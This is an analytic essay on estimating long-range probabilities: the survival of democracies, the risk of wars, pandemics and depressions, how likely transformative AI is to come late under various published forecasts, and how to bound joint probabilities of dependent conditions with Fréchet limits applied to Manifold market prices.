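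Asking specialists is an alternative to counting. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly surveys several hundred colleagues about American democracy. The surveys in Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) include 568 experts, who in July 2026 rated it at 60 out of 100 on average. That was up from a low of 53 in April 2025 but below the 67 of November 2024. They also gave probabilities for which of four systems would best describe the country in 2032:

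| System in 2032 | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on those in power | 24% |
| Free and fair elections, only moderate checks | 41% |
| Unfair, tilted elections and weak checks | 27% |
| Those in power can't be voted out and face no real checks | 8% |

The experts thus put the chance of unfair elections or worse at 35%, nearly a hundred times the chance of breakdown over six years implied by Treisman's V-Dem rate, which is about 0.4%. Much of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. Treisman's rate is the chance that a country that is still a democracy stops being one. But 41% of the experts in the same survey said that elections in the United States were already unfair and tilted, with weak checks on power, and for them the 35% is largely the chance that the present situation persists. It would therefore be a mistake to convert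 the 35% into a yearly breakdown rate of 7%.

The experts may also be too gloomy. Bright Line Watch found that they overestimated how often bad events would happen in past surveys, so it now adjusts their forecasts of particular events. The midterm elections of November 2026 gave some support to the optimists. The political scientist Frances Lee had predicted that they would follow the normal pattern, and called this "falsifiable optimism". In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026), she reports that the president's party lost about as many seats as history would suggest, that turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century, and that Trump accepted the results.

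That is evidence against the view that the elections would be a sham, but much weaker evidence against V-Dem's downgrade, which rested mainly on Congress, the courts and civil liberties. In its *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) for July to October, Freedom House classed one of the eight areas it follows as stable, five as under pressure and two as of serious concern. If the condition is that voters can still remove the government, a forecaster who started at 0.07% a year for the United States should probably go well above that, perhaps to 0.5 or 1%. If the condition requires strong checks on power throughout the period, it already fails, so no yearly rate is needed.

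### Several democracies at once

A long-range plan seldom depends on only one country. "The major democracies survive" is a joint scenario, like the earlier one about the European Union's 27 members. Suppose there are ten major democracies, each with a 0.5% chance of breakdown per year and so an 89% chance of lasting 24 years. The chance that all ten last is 0.995^240, or about 30%, if their fates are independent, and 89% if they all break down together or not at all. The right figure lies between 30% and 89%, depending on how much one breakdown raises the chance of another.

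The problem shrinks if the rate is low enough. If every G7 country has the 0.07% rate that Treisman estimated for the United States, there is an 89% chance that none fails, even if failures are independent. That rate is probably too low for Germany, Italy and Japan, which have been democracies for a much shorter time.

The list of countries needs care because some may already not count as democracies. V-Dem classifies India, often called the world's largest democracy, as an electoral autocracy, a regime that holds multiparty elections without enough freedom or fairness to count as democratic. Nord and colleagues put Hungary in the same category. Under that classification, a condition requiring every member of the European Union to remain a democracy would be false from the start.

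### Garfinkel's long view

In his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel looked much further ahead, to a thousand years from now. He estimated about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people would then live under "proper democracy" than do today, assuming that at least a million people are still around and still largely govern themselves. He counts a state as a proper democracy if its most important figures are chosen, at least indirectly, in elections where much of the population can vote and votes count more or less equally. After discussion with readers, he lowered the estimate to 65%, which he called mostly made up.

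His main reason is the base rate, since dictatorship was the normal form of government for nearly all of the about five thousand years that states have existed. Democracy has been common for perhaps two hundred years, and a trend that short may not last. Democracy in ancient Greece flourished for a couple of centuries and then died out. Witch-hunting spread across early modern Europe and had practically vanished two centuries later. He concedes that other trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer.

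Garfinkel also draws on an explanation by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson for why democracy spread when it did. They argue that landowning elites had much to lose from giving poor farmers the vote, because land is easy to seize and divide. Factory owners resisted democracy less because they had less to fear from voters and more to fear from strikes and urban crowds. If they are right, democracy depends on ordinary people's labour being valuable, and widespread automation could take that value away.

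Readers raised good objections. One was that he had shown how rare democracy used to be, but had not counted how often trends that had run for two centuries continued, and a few examples of reversals don't show that. Another was that for most of their history people lived in small bands of foragers, many of which may have made decisions together and resisted would-be rulers. If the reference class is all of human history, autocracy starts to look like the exception, although archaeologists disagree about how equal those bands were. One could equally restrict the class to industrial states, among which democracy has done well. A third objection, from research on how democracies end, was that parties, armies and citizens adapt to an established democracy, so it can outlast the conditions that produced it.

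I think these objections bring the argument closer to even odds for a reader who accepts them, but they don't refute it. At a constant rate, a 65% chance over a thousand years is about 0.1% a year, or 2.5% over the 24 years to 2050. So someone could share all of Garfinkel's pessimism and still plan confidently for mid-century.

His measure also behaves differently from a list of named countries. According to Nord and colleagues, the share of the world's people living in democracies fell from 50% in 2005 to 26% in 2025. That is already a substantial decline, and much of it came from reclassifying India. The share could recover as quickly if India were classified as a democracy again.

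### War, pandemic and economic collapse

The other half of stability is that no major global shock occurs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast disasters up to 2100 and tried to change one another's minds. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median forecasts:

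| Catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 9% | 20% |
| From AI | 2% | 12% |
| From nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| From an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |

If the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years, a 9% total implies a yearly rate of 0.12%, and a 20% total implies 0.29%. The chance of no such catastrophe in 24 years would then be 97% or 93%, respectively. AI accounts for most of the gap between the groups' totals. Because the totals include AI disasters, a forecaster who uses them for a scenario in which AI comes late may count those disasters twice, once as shocks and again under AI.

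After months of argument, the superforecasters and experts had hardly moved towards each other. In 2025 the institute scored the questions that had come due and found the two groups about equally accurate. This result helps little in choosing between 9% and 20%, because good short-range forecasts do not show that someone understands unprecedented events.

The greater difficulty for planners is that the tournament's threshold, like Caplan and Karnofsky's, is too high for most plans. A tenth of humanity, the tournament's threshold, is now about 800 million people. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive and Covid-19 a fraction of 1%, so neither would count. Rates for smaller events are much higher.

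There have been two world wars since 1815, a rate of just under 1% a year, which gives an 80% chance of avoiding another for 24 years. Starting the count in 1900 raises the rate to 1.6% and lowers the chance to 68%, while starting in 1946 gives a rate of zero. Direct wars between great powers have been more common. A list since 1815 might include the Crimean War, France against Austria in 1859, Austria against Prussia in 1866, the Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars, both world wars, the Soviet–Japanese border war of 1939, and Korea, where Chinese and American troops fought each other. Nine wars in 211 years is a rate of 4.3% a year, which gives only a 35% chance of avoiding another for 24 years. A condition of "no war" without any qualification is too strict to be useful, since the United States was at war with Iran in 2026.

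Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used four centuries of records to estimate the yearly chance of an outbreak on the scale of Covid-19 at about 2%. They put the yearly chance of one as severe as the 1918 influenza at between 0.3% and 1.9%, depending on the period. At those rates, the chance of going 24 years without an outbreak on the scale of Covid-19 is 62%, and the chance of going that long without one as severe as the 1918 influenza is between 63% and 93%.

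Barro and Ursúa's *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (2008) found that a country entered an economic collapse, defined as a fall of at least 10% in output or consumption per head, in about 3.5% of years. At that rate, a country has only a 43% chance of avoiding one for 24 years. Many of these collapses came with the world wars, though, so a forecaster who multiplies this 43% by a separate probability of peace will count the same disasters twice. A worldwide depression is rarer. The 1930s are the one clear case in the past century, which suggests a rate of about 1% a year.

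Newer estimates mostly concern specific dangers. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. In 2025 the institute asked specialists about human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. If it stayed constant for 24 years, the lower rate would imply a 93% chance of no such epidemic, and the higher rate a 70% chance.

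A more alarming 2025 survey by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that about 40% of the strategists it asked expected another world war within ten years. This share of respondents is easy to misread as the probability of a war. If each of those people thought a war 55% likely and everyone else thought it 5% likely, the average credence would be 25%. The survey suggests that many informed people are worried, but it doesn't measure how likely they think a war is.

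The chance of avoiding a major shock depends heavily on the threshold for counting one. If the annual chance is 1% for a world war, 2% for a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 and 1% for a worldwide depression, and the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them for 24 years is about 38%. At the superforecasters' rate for shocks that meet the tournament's threshold, the chance of avoiding one over the same period is 97%.

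### How far to trust a constant rate

The 81 years since the last world war are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the risk of a world war were 1% a year, there would still be a 44% chance of going 81 years without one, so the long peace gives little reason to think that the danger has passed. At 2% a year the chance would be 19%, and it would fall below 5% only at rates above about 3.6%.

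The calm is more informative about wars between great powers. By the list above, the last one ended in 1953, and at 4.3% a year the chance of going 73 years without another is only about 4%. This suggests that the rate has fallen, and nuclear weapons are an obvious possible cause, but the evidence is weaker than the 4% figure implies because the starting date was chosen after seeing the calm that followed. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested the long peace against the record of wars since 1823 and found that it would have to last at least another century before it could be distinguished statistically from chance.

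Rates can also rise. If h changes from year to year, the chance of survival is the product of each year's (1 − h). If a danger has a yearly probability of 0.5% for eight years, 1% for the next eight and 2% for the eight after that, the chance of getting through all 24 years is 75%, compared with 89% if the rate had stayed at 0.5%. Marani and colleagues think that the yearly probability of extreme epidemics could as much as triple in the coming decades, as people come into contact with more animal diseases. For democracies the evidence points the other way, since the risk falls with age in Treisman's models.

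The risk to democratic stability is sometimes concentrated at particular times. The experts Bright Line Watch surveyed expected American democracy to score 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins. If they are right, much of the risk through 2050 depends on one election, so spreading it evenly over those years would be a mistake. A forecaster can revise the rate once the result is known.

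A constant rate is more useful for reading short-range forecasts. Since December 2025, Metaculus has hosted a set of questions about threats to American democracy, such as whether a court will hold part of the executive in contempt. Forecasts for 2025–2026 drifted down during 2026 as the time left shrank. Bright Line Watch adjusted for this by assuming a constant rate and found that most forecasts had barely changed since January, which suggests that forecasters had not become much more optimistic. The forecasters still missed some events. For example, they gave a 7% chance to a senior military leader joining an election campaign or taking a civilian executive post, when a former vice admiral had already met the criteria by filing to run for Congress in January.

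Uncertainty about the yearly rate h also affects the estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks h is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The chance of surviving 24 years is 98% at the lower rate and 62% at the higher one, so the correct estimate is their average, 80%. Averaging the rates first, to 1.05%, gives 78%. The difference is negligible over 24 years, but over a century the correct method gives 52% and the averaged rate gives 35%, because the worlds that survive that long are mostly the ones where the rate was low all along.

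## Estimating the probability that transformative AI comes late

Transformative AI has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a yearly rate. Forecasters instead publish timelines, which give the probability of arrival by one or more dates. The probability of delay is whatever the timeline leaves over:

P(no arrival by year T) = 1 − P(arrival by year T)

Someone who gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 must give a 70% chance to it arriving later or never. Most forecasters publish only a median and perhaps a range, which gives the probability of delay for two or three dates. They also forecast different milestones, and some assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

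### Current forecasts read as probabilities of delay

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, uses one of the most demanding milestones. It defines AGI as AI on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

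The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, to which they give an 80% chance. The overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, not 50%, which leaves a 60% chance of delay past 2050. The same calculation gives an 80% chance of delay past 2039 and a 40% chance past 2065, and the experts reach even odds of AGI only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a median of 2047, which implies a 60% chance of delay past 2047. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.

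Metaculus forecasters expected a much earlier date. In late October 2026, their median for the first "general AI system" was November 2030, with a 25% chance that it would arrive before March 2028 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after October 2036. The system must pass a long conversation test against judges trying to identify it as an AI, do well on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a model car from instructions, but none of these tests measures an effect on the economy.

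The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which leaves 35–65% for later. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

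The November update gives no probabilities for 2040 or 2050, but an earlier one offers some guidance. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each forecast an "automated coder" in August. This is AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table reads all these forecasts as probabilities of delay past the end of each year:

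| Forecaster | Milestone | After 2030 | After 2040 | After 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, as the panel defines it | Over 80% | Just under 80% | About 60% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, as the panel defines it | Over 60% | Over 60% | Just under 60% |
| Metaculus | General AI system | Just under 50% | Under 25% | Under 25% |
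| Eli Lifland, August | Automated coder | Just under 50% | 10–50% | 10–50% |
| Brendan Halstead, August | Automated coder | 10–50% | 10–50% | About 10% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August | Automated coder | Under 10% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

The last three rows assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. They also give only a minimum for more demanding milestones, which should come after automated coding.

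A forecaster's median is a poor guide to the chance they give to a long delay. Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive before October 2070.

### How much is definition and how much is belief

The panel's experts put delay past 2040 at just under 80%, and Metaculus forecasters put it below 25%. The panel's answers to a second question suggest that much of this gap could come from the choice of milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave 35% to level 8 (a technology of the century, such as electricity), 24% to level 9 (a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (comparable to the rise of humans).

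They therefore gave 70% to an impact at least as great as electricity's and 35% to one at least as great as agriculture's. The Industrial Revolution probably belongs near the border between levels 8 and 9. A forecaster who defines transformative AI by its impact would read the chance of delay past 2040 as 30% or 65%, depending on the side of the border, although the same panel put AGI's delay at nearly 80%. Changing the milestone moved the answer by 15 to 50 points without changing the people. (Comparing an average with a median accounts for some of that.)

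The gap between this panel and the AI Futures Project must come mostly from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The Project gives at least a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The panel's experts give about a 20% chance that AI will beat the 90th percentile by 2039, even though that is a lower bar and should be reached sooner. The panel's conditions on price, commercial release and agreement among panellists could add a few years, but hardly twelve. Some of the gap also reflects timing, since the panel answered six months earlier.

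People can disagree widely even when they share a definition. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would come after April 2030, and Lifland gave nearly 50%, although they work in the same organisation and had built their forecasts on the same model. In a review for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded that definitions cause some of the disagreement over AGI dates, but that people with similar training and the same data often still reach very different conclusions.

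Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they disagree about what test scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Two such people can expect the same scores on next year's tests and still differ about the date of AGI, because one thinks the scores are a poor guide to real work. In the survey Epoch AI examined, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Accurate predictions for one year are therefore weak evidence about whose long-range date is better.

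### Tasks and occupations

The wording of a survey question alone can move AI researchers' forecasts by decades. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The survey also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and that forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

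This is odd, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation of labour also requires deployment in the economy, but AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so that explanation doesn't fit the question. Respondents may instead have pictured a surgeon or a head teacher, with all the awkward parts of the job, when they read "occupation", and something small and well defined when they read "task".

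The estimate also depends on how researchers combine the answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions and reports the median expert's view instead of an average curve. It puts the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. This implies an 80% chance of delay past 2048, whereas the original analysis of tasks, using the same survey, implies a little under 50%. At least a quarter of the experts gave automation by 2048 a probability of 1% or less.

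The gap between the two wordings was even larger in 2022, when the medians were 2060 and 2164. Both moved earlier within a year, by 13 and 48 years. Todd reports that in another survey, of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026. This is a single question about a field where AI has done unusually well, but an apparent error of 28 years in a forecast less than two years old is a reason to distrust the other late dates from such surveys.

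AI Impacts asked survey respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so their probabilities of delay don't include delays from a great war or a similar disaster.

### The evidence from 2026

The best argument for early arrival is that progress sped up when many forecasters expected the old pace to continue. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

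There is also some evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, METR estimated that scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

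Lifland and colleagues had not expected so large an effect. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave it less than a 4% chance of appearing by November. The METR study was the biggest reason they moved their dates earlier. When they extended the recent pace of progress with no further acceleration, they projected a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.

The study has weak points, though. METR removed from the public version the evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the change. The study describes the 80% as a guess. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and a speed-up of 1.1 would leave very little to attribute to AI. Most of the tests also had clear goals and checkable results, unlike much human work.

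Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment. People who expect late arrival often cite this, but it barely favours either side, because Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effects by now.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, based on experienced workers' judgments of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030.

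Those figures are consistent with a late date if the threshold for transformative AI is strict. Mertens and colleagues count work of "minimally sufficient quality" as a success, and an employee who fell below that standard one time in ten would not be among the best in the profession. Their tasks also include only text. But their data stop just before October 2025, when METR thinks progress accelerated. If the acceleration extends to ordinary work, success rates will rise sooner than Mertens and colleagues project.

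Forecasters' revisions are evidence too. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year and 2027 in December 2022. A forecaster who keeps revising in one direction has probably been reacting too slowly, which is a reason for readers to move further in that direction than the latest revision. But *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

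Progress has been slower than in *AI 2027*, which was meant to be a fast scenario, but not drastically slower. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, a delay of at most two years rather than decades.

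On this evidence, the expert panel's 60% chance of delay past 2050 looks too high for any milestone that depends only on what AI can do. The panel answered before METR's study, and forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Lowering the estimate to a few percent is harder to justify, because that requires confidence that no obstacle will last 24 years, and in August neither Lifland nor Halstead had that confidence about coding alone. At the opposite extreme, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* implies more than a 99% chance of delay past 2043.

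### The routes to delay

A probability of delay is easier to check when the forecaster names its causes. The simplest cause is a technical stall. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander mentions that shortages of computing power or fundamental limits to the current approach could make AGI late. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. AI could make up for both slowdowns if it takes over enough of the research. A forecaster who expects a long stall therefore has to think that it will begin before AI can do most AI research, or that automated researchers will run into the same limits.

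AI companies could also run out of money. Training each new generation of models takes a lot of investment, which depends on investors expecting a return. So far revenue has beaten most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. A crash could still come, but the chips and the published methods would survive it, as the internet survived the collapse of technology shares in 2000. A crash seems much more likely to delay transformative AI by a few years than until 2050.

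Slow adoption delays transformative AI only if the definition requires economic change. Alexander expects superhuman AI to exist before businesses have finished adopting AI of roughly human ability. Metaculus forecasters expect world output to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI, with the middle half of their distribution between 3.4% and 11.6%. That would be extraordinary growth, doubling the economy in about ten years, but it is far below the 20–30% a year in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. They also expect the share of Americans with a job to fall from roughly 60% today to about 40% by then. Only 35 people answered the growth question and 28 the jobs question, but their forecasts show how transformative AI could arrive earlier by a test of employment than by a test of growth.

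Governments or companies could also slow AI on purpose, and in 2026 that became a serious possibility. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more moderate pace, and that in five national polls between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that whoever wins in AI wins overall. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown, and an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear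 arms treaties of the Cold War.

*Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (Oscar, December 2026) reports the results of a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. TED-AI is the Project's name for AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would delay it by a year or more. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up and whether it would agree to slow down too.

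Oscar added these delays to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which made the median dates only seven to nine months later. That matters a great deal if "late" means after 2028. In Oscar's example, a forecaster's probability that no such AI arrives by the end of 2028 rises from about 20% without pacing to about 40% with it. If "late" means after 2050, a delay of a year or two makes almost no difference, and only a pause lasting decades would matter much.

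A war could delay transformative AI for longer than a financial crash could. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a war there could destroy the factories. That would make transformative AI late, but the world would not be politically stable.

### How much of the delay comes from a pause

Suppose that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 if nobody pauses AI development, and a 30% chance if governments agree on a long pause. Let p be the probability of such a pause. Two kinds of world reach 2050 without AGI:

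P(no AGI by 2050) = 0.2 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p = 0.2 + 0.5p

The term 0.2 × (1 − p) covers worlds with no pause, where AGI is late for some other reason. The term 0.7 × p covers worlds with a pause. The two are equal when 0.9p = 0.2, or p ≈ 22%:

| Probability of a pause | No pause, no AGI by 2050 | Pause, no AGI by 2050 | Total | Share of the total with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 19.4% | 2.1% | 21.5% | 10% |
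| 10% | 18% | 7% | 25% | 28% |
| 22% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 31% | 50% |
| 40% | 12% | 28% | 40% | 70% |

Once a pause is more than about 22% likely, most of the probability of reaching 2050 without AGI therefore lies in worlds with a pause. A forum comment that used the same numbers put the threshold at 40% because it compared 0.2 with 0.5p, which is only the increase that a pause causes. At p = 40%, the probability of a pause and no AGI by 2050 is 28%, but in 8 of those 28 points AGI would have been late anyway. The pause is responsible for the other 20 points, which are half of the 40% total probability of no AGI by 2050.

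Both thresholds are correct, but they apply to different questions. The 22% threshold applies to whether there was probably a pause, given that AGI has not arrived by 2050. The 40% threshold applies to whether pauses cause most of the delay, and it holds only if AGI would have been as likely to come early in the worlds that pause, had they not paused, as in the worlds that don't.

The threshold depends heavily on the probability that AI would arrive soon without a pause. Raising that probability from 80% to 95% lowers the threshold from 22% to about 7%, because AI is then less likely to be late for other reasons. People with the shortest timelines should therefore be the most inclined to attribute late AI to a deliberate pause.

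Choosing p is the hard part. The Swift Centre's 19% is too broad because it includes delays of only one year. Another participant in the forum discussion put the chance of a coordinated pause of more than three decades at about 3%. If that estimate is right, such a pause accounts for only a tenth of the scenarios without AGI by 2050. In the rest, either AI is harder to build than most current forecasters think or something has gone badly wrong.

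## Combining the conditions when they depend on one another

A war that delays transformative AI also ends the political stability that the joint scenario depends on, so a forecaster can't just multiply the probability of delay by the probability of stability. The chain rule accounts for this dependence, but it requires conditional probabilities, and most published forecasts give only marginal ones. Marginal probabilities still limit how high or low the joint probability can be, however the conditions are related.

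### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

A square with an area of 1 can represent every possible future, and two circles inside it can represent two events. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, draw such circles with areas of 0.29 and 0.22. The area where they overlap is the probability that both events happen. If the smaller circle lies wholly inside the larger one, the overlap is at its maximum of 0.22. If the circles don't touch, it is zero. Independence is one case in between, with an overlap of 0.29 × 0.22, or about 0.064.

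The mathematician Maurice Fréchet published the general limits in 1935. For n conditions with marginal probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n hold) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

A joint scenario can't be more probable than its least probable condition. Its probability is lowest when no two conditions fail in the same future, because the probability that at least one fails is then the sum of their individual failure probabilities. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the lower limit. If three conditions each have a 95% chance of holding, the probability that all three hold is at least 85% (1 − 3 × 0.05) and at most 95%.

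Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, notes that these limits are the best possible. Some pattern of dependence reaches each end of the interval, so narrowing it requires further information. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) uses limits of this kind when no model of the dependence can be defended. Such limits work well for a few conditions that are each very likely, but badly for long lists like deBoer's.

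### Seventeen conditions and one market price

In April 2026, traders on Manifold separately priced deBoer's 17 conditions for a "normal" US economy. The prices ranged from 92%, for conditions such as income inequality staying below a very high threshold, to 71%, for no occupational category losing half its jobs. They sum to 14.70. Subtracting 16, one less than the number of conditions, gives a negative number, so the lower limit on the probability that all 17 hold is zero.

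| Method | Probability that all 17 hold |
|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0% |
| Multiplying the 17 prices | 8% |
| Market on all 17 together, February 2026 | 61% |
| Upper limit | 71% |

The product is low and sensitive to small changes in the prices. One commenter on the site rounded every price to 90% and got 17%. The average price was between 86% and 87%, and over 17 conditions that difference halves the product.

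Traders could enforce the upper limit. If the market on all 17 conditions rose to 75% while the jobs condition stayed at 71%, a trader could pay 71 for a share that pays 100 if the jobs condition holds, and 25 for a share that pays 100 if deBoer loses. At least one of the two must pay out, so the trader would spend 96 and get back at least 100. Prices between zero and 71% offer no such guaranteed profit, because each is consistent with some pattern of dependence.

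The conditions are likely to depend strongly on one another. A depression would raise unemployment and lower output, share prices and labour force participation together, and a sudden AI boom might break the limits on productivity, profits and programmers' jobs in the same year. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fire or flood disables several components at once. Ferson and colleagues point out that such failures often matter more than random breakdowns of single parts. They make a backup pump less useful, because it tends to fail when the main pump does. But they make it more likely that all 17 conditions hold, because with the marginal probabilities fixed, failures that come together leave more futures with no failure.

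The prices also suggest how tightly the failures cluster. The 17 probabilities of failure sum to 2.30, which is the average number of broken conditions however the conditions depend on one another. If deBoer loses in only 39% of futures, and no condition breaks in the other 61%, then the losing futures must average 2.30 / 0.39, or about six, broken conditions.

That reading takes the separate prices at face value, which is risky because they were recorded on a different date from the joint price and attracted little trading. The difference in dates is the smaller problem, since neither set of prices moved much. The market on all 17 conditions stood at 60% on 18 February, with 153 traders, and at 61% on Manifold five days later, with 182. The nearest separate prices, from 8 March, multiply to 8.3%. By April only two of the 17 had moved, by one and two points, and only one trader had joined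 the 65 already there.

The low volume is more worrying. Trades on the separate conditions totaled about 46,000 units of Manifold's play money, or roughly 2,700 per condition. On the joint market, a single trader offered 2,000 units against deBoer at 66%, so the price could not rise above that level until others had taken the whole offer. A trader who is certain that a condition will hold also gains little by correcting its price, since a share bought at 92% returns less than 9% over almost three years.

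So the separate prices may simply be too low. One trader thought each condition had at most a one in a thousand chance of failing, except perhaps the one about occupational categories. In *zeshen's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, zeshen likewise sided with deBoer on everything except that condition. If the jobs condition has a 71% chance of holding and each of the other 16 has a 99.9% chance, the Fréchet limits are 69% and 71%, so dependence hardly matters. A less extreme correction, with 71% for jobs, 90% for productivity and 99% for each of the other 15, gives 55% if the conditions are independent, which is close to the market's 61%.

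The gap between 8% and 61% is therefore a reason not to multiply 17 market prices, but it doesn't measure how strongly the conditions depend on one another. Both explanations are probably partly right.

Salako's main result extends the limits on the chance that all n conditions hold to the chance that at least k of them do. On the April prices, the chance that five or more conditions break is at most 2.30 / 5, or 46%, so the chance that at least 13 of the 17 hold is at least 54%, whatever the dependence. That lower limit is useful to a firm that could survive any four breaches, even though the lower limit for all 17 is zero.

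### Three conditions

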